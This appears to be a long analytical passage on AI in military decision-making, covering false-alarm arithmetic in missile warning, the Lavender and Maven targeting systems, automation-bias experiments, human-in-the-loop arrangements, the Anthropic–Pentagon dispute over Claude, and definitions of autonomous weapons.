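Chance that an alarm is real: 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.0876) ≈ 1.1%

This system gives a false alarm only about once in eleven years, but real attacks are so much rarer that about 89 out of 90 alarms are false. An officer who hears that the system is right in 99.999% of its checks might conclude that an alarm almost certainly means an attack. This conclusion ignores how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

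Changing one assumption at a time shows what would make an alarm more believable.

| Assumption | False alarms per year | Real alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.0876 | 0.00099 | 1.1% |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 0.00876 | 0.00099 | 10% |
| An attack is ten times likelier | 0.0876 | 0.0099 | 10% |
| Two sensors with independent errors must agree | 0.0000009 | 0.00098 | 99.9% |
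| Two sensors must agree, but 1% of false alarms fool both | 0.00088 | 0.00098 | 53% |

Better software helps, but after a tenfold improvement nine in ten alarms are still false. A tenfold rise in the chance of an attack has the same effect. An alarm deserves more belief in a crisis, but, as Wolfers observed, nobody can objectively measure the chance of a future attack. Officials have to estimate it themselves, and if they are frightened, they will find the same alarm more convincing.

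A second sensor helps far more. Before retaliating, the United States requires two different sources, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an incoming missile, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that China probably lacks such a safeguard, though they say outsiders can't be sure. Chinese researchers have worked on machine learning that merges data from several sensors into one result. Merging saves time and reduces the effect of noise in any single sensor, but an operator who sees only the combined result may not know whether the radar and the satellite agreed. The table's last row shows how much protection a second sensor loses if even a few errors affect both sensors.

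Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to distinguish real alarms from false ones and so give leaders more time to decide. Similarly, Horowitz argues more generally that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, and that tired or angry people make fatal mistakes too. Recognizing a launch faster could give a leader more time to think carefully. This is plausible, but the extra minutes are most useful if somebody spends them looking for independent evidence. A state that plans to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, has very few minutes to spare.

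False alarms also affect security under Baldwin's definition, because they can cause damage. If the government in the first example retaliated after one false alarm in a hundred, its chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake would be about 1 in 1,140 a year, nearly as high as the chance of the attack it fears. A warning system can therefore make its owner less secure, even if it detects almost every attack.

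### What Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported five incoming American missiles. The report had passed the prescribed checks, according to bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, and the regulations required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to pass it on. Instead, he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that the system had mistaken unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

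Petrov relied on two things that were not in the satellite data. He thought that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested. Both lower the 1.1% chance, calculated above, that the alarm was real. If one real attack in fifty would start with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms look that small, the chance falls to about 0.02%. The system's newness lowers it further, because an untested system probably gives more false alarms. Petrov made no such calculation, and he admitted years later that he had never been entirely sure.

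A machine could have applied Petrov's first reason for doubting the alarm, although people often cite him as proof that machines cannot replace human judgement. Programmers could have written it into the software as a rule to distrust warnings of small attacks, or a learned system could have picked it up from simulations. However, an enemy who knew of the rule might have opened a war with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. Petrov's second reason is harder to automate. He could ask whether the warning system itself was faulty, but its designers had not built it to check that.

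Horowitz notes that the false alarm did not involve machine learning, so AI did not create this danger. He worries that countries that completely trust AI warning systems will employ fewer watch officers or none, and that any who remain will be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

### People with a score

The most detailed account of software that rates people as threats concerns Lavender, one of the Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the system rates almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. The army supplied data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the program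 looked for people with similar characteristics. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had described a machine of this kind in a book. His examples of suspicious characteristics included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

At its peak, the officers said, Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that the system had correctly identified links to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved its general use. One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person was a man. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks.

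The 90% is the share of people on the list who were linked to Hamas, whereas the error rate in the missile example is the share of all the system's checks that are wrong. If the 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people marked had no such link. A system could make that many errors while wrongly marking only about one in 600 of the other people in Gaza. As with missiles, a small error rate produces many mistakes when nearly everyone the system examines is harmless.

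There are good reasons to doubt that the 90% held. The senior officer said that the army lowered its threshold for attack on days without enough targets. The evidence against the people added this way was weaker, so mistakes among them should be more common than in the original sample. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers whom he did not consider militants. Phones also change hands in wartime. The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, considers the possibility that Lavender also receives facial recognition data. If it does, false matches would add to the errors.

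The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They denied to the Guardian that they use any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) say that nobody may identify a target from the database alone. They say an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians.

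The two accounts could both be accurate on some points, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. But they also disagree about what the software does. On that question, +972 Magazine has footage of a 2023 lecture as well as its anonymous sources. In the lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He said that Israel had used the system in 2021. The lecture makes it hard to believe that the military had no such tool, but it doesn't confirm the figures for Gaza. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also considers it likely that the IDF has a threshold for strikes.

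People in the Israeli army widened the definition of the threat before software made the wider definition practical. In earlier wars, +972 Magazine's sources said, the army had put only senior commanders on its list of people it could kill in their homes, and officers could check the few dozen names by hand. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to include every member of the group's military wing, whatever their rank. The list became too long to compile by hand, so the army turned to the Lavender software.

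### Can a classifier declare a threat?

All of this treats a threat as something that exists before anyone detects it. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish international relations scholar Ole Wæver instead treats security as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. When state representatives call a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

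Wæver developed this theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They held that a declaration is only an attempt at securitization. It succeeds when an audience accepts that something threatens the survival of a referent object, such as the state, and that the danger justifies breaking the normal rules. For Baldwin, a new way of finding threats does not change the concept of security. Wæver's theory is more open to change because it defines security by an act, and a machine that could perform that act would be a new kind of security actor.

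A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. If it gives a man in Gaza a rating of 87, that rating is closer to a thermometer reading than to a claim that Israel's survival is at stake or a request for special powers. But officials can decide in advance that a reading must be acted on. A law can make a speed camera's reading trigger a binding fine, and +972 Magazine's sources said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's outputs as orders. On their account, commanders had already declared a whole category of people to be targets, and the software supplied the names.

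In *Securing with algorithms*, Amoore and Raley (2017) argue that algorithms help define what counts as a threat, as well as identify who poses one. The data-mining programs of 2001 mostly looked for patterns in transaction records, from which analysts could draw up rules. According to Amoore and Raley, learned systems start without fixed criteria for a threat and "abductively generate the threats and targets" from patterns in vast amounts of data. (Abduction means reasoning from observations to an explanation that fits them.) The algorithm selects which people come to an analyst's attention, and the analyst has no meaningful access to how it selects them. Amoore and Raley call this a new form of political authority. It also affects people the software passes over, since an analyst may never consider them.

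Machine selection of threats is difficult to explain with a theory built around declarations, because it happens thousands of times without any speech or debate. This difficulty is older than machine learning. In the early 2000s, the French scholar Didier Bigo argued that police and border officials turn people into threats through routine work with files and profiles. Later research found people and software doing such work together. In *Decisions at the data border*, Hall (2017) studied the role of discretion in security decisions among staff who process data at a European border targeting centre.

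### What people still choose

An obvious objection to Amoore and Raley is that people choose the categories and the thresholds. They concede much of this, writing that an algorithm contains "a teeming array of past human decisions", including which data to train it on and how sensitive to make it. The cases above support the objection. American commanders accept more false alarms about threats to troops abroad than about an attack on their own country. The senior officer said Lavender's list grew or shrank depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Even when a program learns without labels and only reports unusual behaviour, somebody has to decide that such behaviour is dangerous.

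The reply shows that people remain responsible, but it overstates how much they control. People who choose the examples for a learned system do not choose the rule it derives from them. The Unit 8200 commander wrote that people select the first suspicious characteristics and the machine later finds more on its own. An army can therefore approve the category "militant" and a rating threshold of, say, 80 without anyone approving the pattern that put a particular man above it. The officers who acted on such ratings may not have known that the training data included civil defence workers.

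Amoore and Raley conclude that we should stop treating the human "in the loop" as the sole decision-maker, because people and algorithms produce decisions together. This describes the process well, but it makes it harder to say who should answer for a mistaken killing. They also insist that algorithmic systems are not inscrutable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the analyst can't see how a name came up. Perhaps both are true, since an investigator with the training data and several months can discover a good deal that an officer can't learn from a rating in 20 seconds.

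Language models come closer than classifiers to declaring a threat. A model could write a memo arguing that a foreign fishing fleet is cover for an invasion, that the nation's survival is at stake and that the government needs emergency powers. A minister might find it persuasive. The memo would still lack official standing, since Wæver reserves the special right for the state and its elites, and no exceptional measures would follow until an official adopted the argument. A government could remove that step by giving a model's warnings legal force in advance, but that would itself be a political decision.

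Acceptance by an audience may be a bigger problem for the theory than the speaker's identity. Petrov was, in effect, the audience for a machine's report, and he rejected it. The officers who used Lavender say the army told them to accept its results, which would have left them little room to do the same. Israel's public could accept or reject the general claim that Hamas endangered the country, but nobody asked it how high a rating should be before the army could bomb a man's home, or whether a civil defence worker counted as a member of Hamas.

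## Decisions made with machine advice

According to its users, Lavender mostly supplied names. Newer decision-support systems also supply much of what a commander needs to act on a name, including a map of the battlefield, a choice of weapon and unit to fire it, and a damage assessment afterwards. A human still formally decides, but software may already have determined most of the decision.

### From data to a strike

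Choosing targets has long been the work of a large staff. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the American process in six steps, following Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence officers search satellite images and intercepted signals and build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and an operations staff turns the plan into orders for air units.

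The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, speeds up several of these steps. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it at a Palantir conference in March. Maven combines enemy positions from radar, drones, satellites and electronic communications in a single picture. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. Maven also identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit a target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The commander chooses by clicking on a screen. After the strike, the software can review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

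The commander can refuse at any point, but each step leaves fewer options to consider. Suppose that software finds 4,000 objects that might be military vehicles, ranks them by importance and shows an officer the first 50, with a unit and a missile already assigned to each. An officer who rejects ten of them has judged only 50 objects, and nobody has judged the other 3,950. The officer also may not know how the software measures importance, which someone else decided, perhaps months earlier. Strategic importance depends on what the war is for, so an officer who works down the list accepts someone else's view of the war's purpose.

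The damage assessment can also hide mistakes. If the software judges a strike by whether the building is gone, a strike on the wrong building looks like a success. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, as saying that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He thinks this matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

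NATO now has its own version of Maven. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June, meaning that it met all the requirements of the command that runs NATO's operations, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a notice that NATO's Joint Warfare Centre posted in August. NATO's military headquarters had first announced this on 30 June, according to Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. The system is also cleared to run on NATO's classified network, and SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports more than 10,000 users. None of this shows whether officers make better decisions with it. The only test that the notice describes in any detail concerned automated scripting and the responses of the opposing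 side, which are tools for running an exercise.

### What is known about Iran

The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and early public statements about AI's role were vague. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify the systems. Klare later cited senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, also say the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

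Accounts of what Claude did within Maven differ. According to Klare, commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and to rank them. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use, but doesn't recommend targets itself. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because an officer who asks in plain English for the ten most important radar stations will get a ranked list whichever component does the ranking.

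The pace of the campaign is better documented. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 American targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing each target was "exceedingly small", though he gave no figure. The pace alone doesn't prove that reviews were short, and the time reviewers spent is not public. Reviewing each of the first 1,000 targets for an hour would take 125 people one eight-hour shift, which a large headquarters could manage, and staff can review many targets before a war begins.

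On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed between 156 and 175 people, depending on the report, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. According to Defense One, the US Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so its data were at least ten years out of date.

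AI's role is still in dispute. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". But according to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, cite a later report that an algorithm identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the mistake. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

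These explanations are compatible. People failed to update a record, software may have passed the record on as a target, and whoever approved the strike seems to have relied on it. Petrov could doubt his satellite because he knew things that were not in its data. An officer who sees only Maven's picture of a building has nothing to compare it with. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at recent images.

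### Approving, intervening and being absent

Officials often answer such worries by promising to keep a human "in the loop". Military writers distinguish three arrangements and use this phrase for one of them. The arrangements differ most clearly in what happens if the human does nothing.

| Role of the human | Usual name | If the human does nothing | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must approve | In the loop | No strike | The human approves without checking |
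| Can intervene | On the loop | The strike goes ahead | The human notices too late |
| Absent | Out of the loop | The strike goes ahead | Only choices made before activation can prevent a mistake |

Cooper's promise that humans will always decide what to shoot describes the first arrangement. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the head of AI in NATO's Maven task force, described something closer to the second in discussing future land warfare with SIGNAL Media. He wants machines to pass data directly to each other and said "the human can only get involved when they have to", though humans would keep enough influence to change the course of a fight that is going badly. An army can move from the first arrangement to the second one task at a time, without announcing a change of policy.

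The names also describe only a person's formal position. An officer who approves every recommendation is in the loop, even if the same strikes would happen without the officer. Ingvild Bode's essay in the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues draws on work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and others. Bode says that people in the loop need authority, information, time and the capacity to deliberate if they are supposed to ensure accountability.

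Control can fail if any one of these is missing. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets lacked time. Whoever approved the strike on Minab may have had time, but lacked information or didn't look for it. Petrov had information and a few minutes, but his authority was doubtful, since regulations told him to pass the warning on. If an army wants officers to reject bad recommendations, its rules should at least allow them to.

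### Experiments on accepting bad advice

Even people who have all four may not use them. Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

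Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent also mattered. The participants were members of the public, so the study doesn't measure how often officers would make the same mistake, but it suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make officers trust it too much.

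In another experiment from 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, showed participants brief images of people marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to recall which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants usually changed their minds when it disagreed, even though the researchers had told them it could be wrong. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers only about 50%, no better than chance.

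Training doesn't reliably remove the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a course in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice on every case and scored about 85%. The other group, whose advice contained planted errors on three of the cases, scored about 73%. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. But the doctors were working in their own field and faced no enemy, and some of them still missed the errors.

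These experiments put strangers in front of an unfamiliar machine for an hour or so. Officers who use Maven every day may learn where it fails, or they may get used to its being right. Either way, a little arithmetic shows how much depends on the person who checks:

Wrong strikes = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes and 100 of them are wrong. If the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, 20 wrong strikes go ahead. If automation bias raises that share to four fifths, 80 do, even though the software and the rule that a human must approve each strike are the same. An army could measure the share of errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the recommendations, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether staff notice.

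### Shared agency and saved time

Bode thinks better reviewers would solve only part of the problem. Talk of "human control" suggests that influence runs only from the person to the machine. She prefers to speak of agency, the capacity to act, which she locates in the relations between people and systems. A decision-support system lets an officer analyse far more data than before. But its output usually lacks the context needed to understand why people behave as they do, which limits the decisions the officer can make. People also lose skills they no longer practise. In her view, such effects come with any close cooperation between people and machines, but armed forces treat them as technical faults that better design will fix.

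Much of what Bode describes applies to any headquarters, because commanders have always depended on others to frame their choices. A general in 1944 picked from options that staff officers had prepared, using maps that somebody else had drawn, and hardly anyone concluded that the maps shared in the decision. However, the general could ask a staff officer why an option was missing, and the officer might admit to a doubt. With a learned system, even the engineers may be unable to explain why one building ranked above another. Bode does not think shared agency excuses anyone. She wants armies to decide whether the person in the loop is there to correct errors or to answer for the result, and then to make that job possible.

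People also make terrible decisions without AI. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and O'Connor notes that investigators blamed mistakes by an overwhelmed crew. Software can rule out some errors of this kind. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that if a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", Maven can keep it out of the targeting process, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore". A similar rule could stop the software from proposing as a target any building that nobody had checked for, say, two years, and might have spared the school in Minab. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them.

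Supporters also argue that AI gives people more time to think. Cole and Wilkinson accept that it frees staff for more complex work, and the head of NATO's Maven task force complained, in a speech reported by AFCEA, that "we're drowning with data". In the essay *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith argues that judgement becomes more valuable as machines make analysis easier. These claims are plausible, but an army can use the time it saves to make better decisions or to make more of them. In Iran, much of the saved time apparently went into more strikes. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Feldstein blames leaders who mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for progress towards victory. The software could not correct this mistake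 because it was not built to assess what the strikes were meant to achieve.

Baldwin's definition of security still applies, since it doesn't mention who makes decisions. Advice from machines is a new answer to his question "by what means?", and it can also change the answer to "at what cost?". An army that cuts its reviews from an hour to 20 seconds accepts more civilian deaths for the sake of its own security, even if no commander approved that trade-off.

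### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have promised human control most readily for nuclear weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision. Neither text is a treaty, and the other five nuclear-armed states (Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) are party to neither.

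The 2022 paper covers the information behind a decision, but Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that it doesn't mention AI. The agreement between Biden and Xi mentions AI but covers only the decision itself. A president could therefore comply with it fully and still order a launch because of a false picture that AI had helped to create.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of Project Maven, considers an automated launch one of the gravest risks, but thinks it is relatively easy to prohibit because experts understand it well. Finding every place where AI could affect what a president believes is harder. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, which also receive information from ordinary sensors, intelligence reports and conventional forces. An analyst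 might use a language model to summarise reports about an enemy's troops, and the summary might later shape a briefing on nuclear options without anyone mentioning the model. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in such assessments, and warns that there may be no time to ask about it in a real crisis.

He wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state planned to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp reported in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were a low priority at the Pentagon, although work continued on some, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyberattacks. Most military AI is going into planning, intelligence and operations, where neither promise clearly applies.

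### When the supplier sets conditions

Companies that supply AI can also restrict what armed forces do with it. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. In 2026 a dispute over Claude went to court.

The Pentagon, now also known as the Department of War, began using Claude for military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed much national security work but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic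 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws this chronology from a later court opinion.

President Trump and Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label usually given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. American forces reportedly still used Claude in the attack on Iran the day after Trump's order. In March the department gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

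Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of restricted models shutting down during an operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

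The government's supporters argue that elected officials should decide how to defend a country, within the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of something essential keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure of having it when they need it. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. In its request for a rehearing, it warned that other companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

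Thayer has a point about reliability, but it supports choosing another supplier more than it supports barring contractors from all business with Anthropic, including non-military work. Anthropic's point about unreliable weapons is a technical judgement, which a supplier is well placed to make. Its objection to surveillance is political, and there it has no special authority, only any seller's right to refuse a sale.

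Anthropic's two prohibitions would still have allowed Claude to be used for ordinary target planning in Iran. The company objected to weapons that act without a human, and according to Cooper, humans made the final decisions in Iran. A mistake like the one in Minab can therefore happen within Anthropic's limits if an officer approves a target from an outdated record.

Governments that buy AI from abroad also worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Cole and Wilkinson describe fears in the British parliament of a "kill switch" in American technology. NATO has responded by keeping Maven's data on its own servers and letting the system run models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns of a less visible kind of dependence. States insist that they alone should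 make the rules for military AI, but officials who rely on companies to explain the technology may not exercise independent judgment when they make those rules, much like an officer who approves whatever Maven proposes. The Pentagon has meanwhile recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

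## Force used by autonomous weapons

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out partly over what an autonomous weapon is. Anthropic wrote of "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon's rules cover "autonomous weapon systems", some of which have been in service since the 1980s. Horowitz and Kahn, who have both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, describe the confusion in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). They write that some people who use these terms are thinking of a cruise missile that can fly without GPS, while others are thinking of a Terminator that decides for itself whom to kill.

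### Four weapons and a definition

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same words in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). In September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a longer definition for the United Nations. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers any combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by the operator.

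"Select" is the difficult word in all three. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) takes it to mean choosing between alternatives according to some criterion. Four weapons show how well this reading works.

Sari does not count landmines as autonomous weapons, even though nobody decides whom a mine will kill, because a mine applies no criterion and only reacts to whatever touches it. Governments also have a practical reason to leave mines out, since another part of the same UN convention already regulates them. Sari's reason works less well for sea mines such as CAPTOR, which the US Navy introduced in the late 1970s. CAPTOR listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo.

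A pilot who fires a homing missile at a particular radar has already chosen the target, and the missile only has to reach it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) explains that American policy classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous. But if the pilot fires the missile into an area and lets it hit any radar it finds there, the missile selects the target.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships, has searched for, tracked and shot at incoming missiles without operator input since 1980. The ICRC counts such defences as autonomous weapons. According to Sari, Britain argued in 2018 that the Phalanx can detect targets but cannot select them by its own reasoning. That standard would exclude nearly every weapon in service. The Phalanx may also fall outside the UN wording, which requires loss of life, because it is meant to destroy missiles.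 However, according to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair said that a system should be judged by its capability rather than its purpose. The Phalanx probably qualifies, because a gun that can hit a missile can also hit a crewed aircraft.

The last case is a drone that loses its radio link. It works like a homing missile if it flies on to the tank its pilot marked, but it is an autonomous weapon if it starts searching for any vehicle that resembles a tank. The chair made the same distinction, counting a particular formation that soldiers have identified as a target people chose, whereas a category of target leaves the choice of individual targets to the system.

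| Weapon | What people choose | What the weapon determines | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Nothing; it reacts to contact | No, though nobody picks the victim |
| Homing missile | One particular target | The path to the target | No |
| Ship's missile defence, in automatic mode | When to switch it on, and what counts as a threat | Which incoming objects to shoot | Yes |
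| Drone without a link, flying to a marked tank | The tank | The path to the tank | No |
| Drone without a link, searching for tanks | The category and the area | Which vehicle to hit | Yes |

The UN text defines autonomous weapons by capability, so a drone with a search mode counts as autonomous even when a pilot flies it all the way to the target. EJIL: Talk! warns that distant sensors might also count as parts of an autonomous weapon simply because they could feed data to one, and might then need the legal review that many states give to new weapons. Horowitz and Kahn want to keep decision-support systems such as Maven out of the category, because a person still decides whether to strike after the software makes its proposal.

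### How much discretion a weapon has

Horowitz and Kahn think it is more useful to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous. They measure autonomy by a weapon's discretion in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on its technology and on how people choose to use it. Engineers have long been adding to this discretion. In 1916 the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. had an "electric dog" that followed a light, and he promised that the same principle would guide torpedoes. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that language models would add much to a weapon at present, because a computer small enough to fit on board suits narrow tasks and a general-purpose model would be much harder to test.

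An example with invented numbers shows how much people's choices matter. A commander sends a drone to search an area for a tank. The drone meets vehicles in random order and attacks the first one that its software labels as a tank. The software correctly labels a real tank 90% of the time and mislabels a civilian vehicle as a tank 1% of the time. If the commander picks an area with one tank and two civilian vehicles, the chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle is about 1%. If the commander picks an area with one tank and 200 civilian vehicles, that chance is about 60% with the same software.

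Autonomy is a matter of degree, which is awkward for lawyers because a treaty ban needs a clear threshold. The ICRC instead proposes banning some uses and restricting others. According to Al-Monitor (2026), one of its officials stressed that it does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has sought bans on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of use. Armed forces have mostly kept to such limits so far, using autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, but the ICRC sees these constraints loosening.

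### What armies have used

The most common AI function in Ukraine's attack drones is terminal guidance. Jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone descends towards its target, so the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still clear, and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs between one and two drones for each hit instead of about seven. This large military advantage doesn't require the drone to select its own target. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) lists terminal guidance as one of many functions in the sequence leading to an attack, along with finding, identifying and prioritising targets.

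Evidence that drones have selected their own targets is much weaker. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Saker Scout drones, made by a Ukrainian company, had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. The company said the drones could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. One claim comes from a manufacturer and the other from Russia's enemy, so both warrant some caution.

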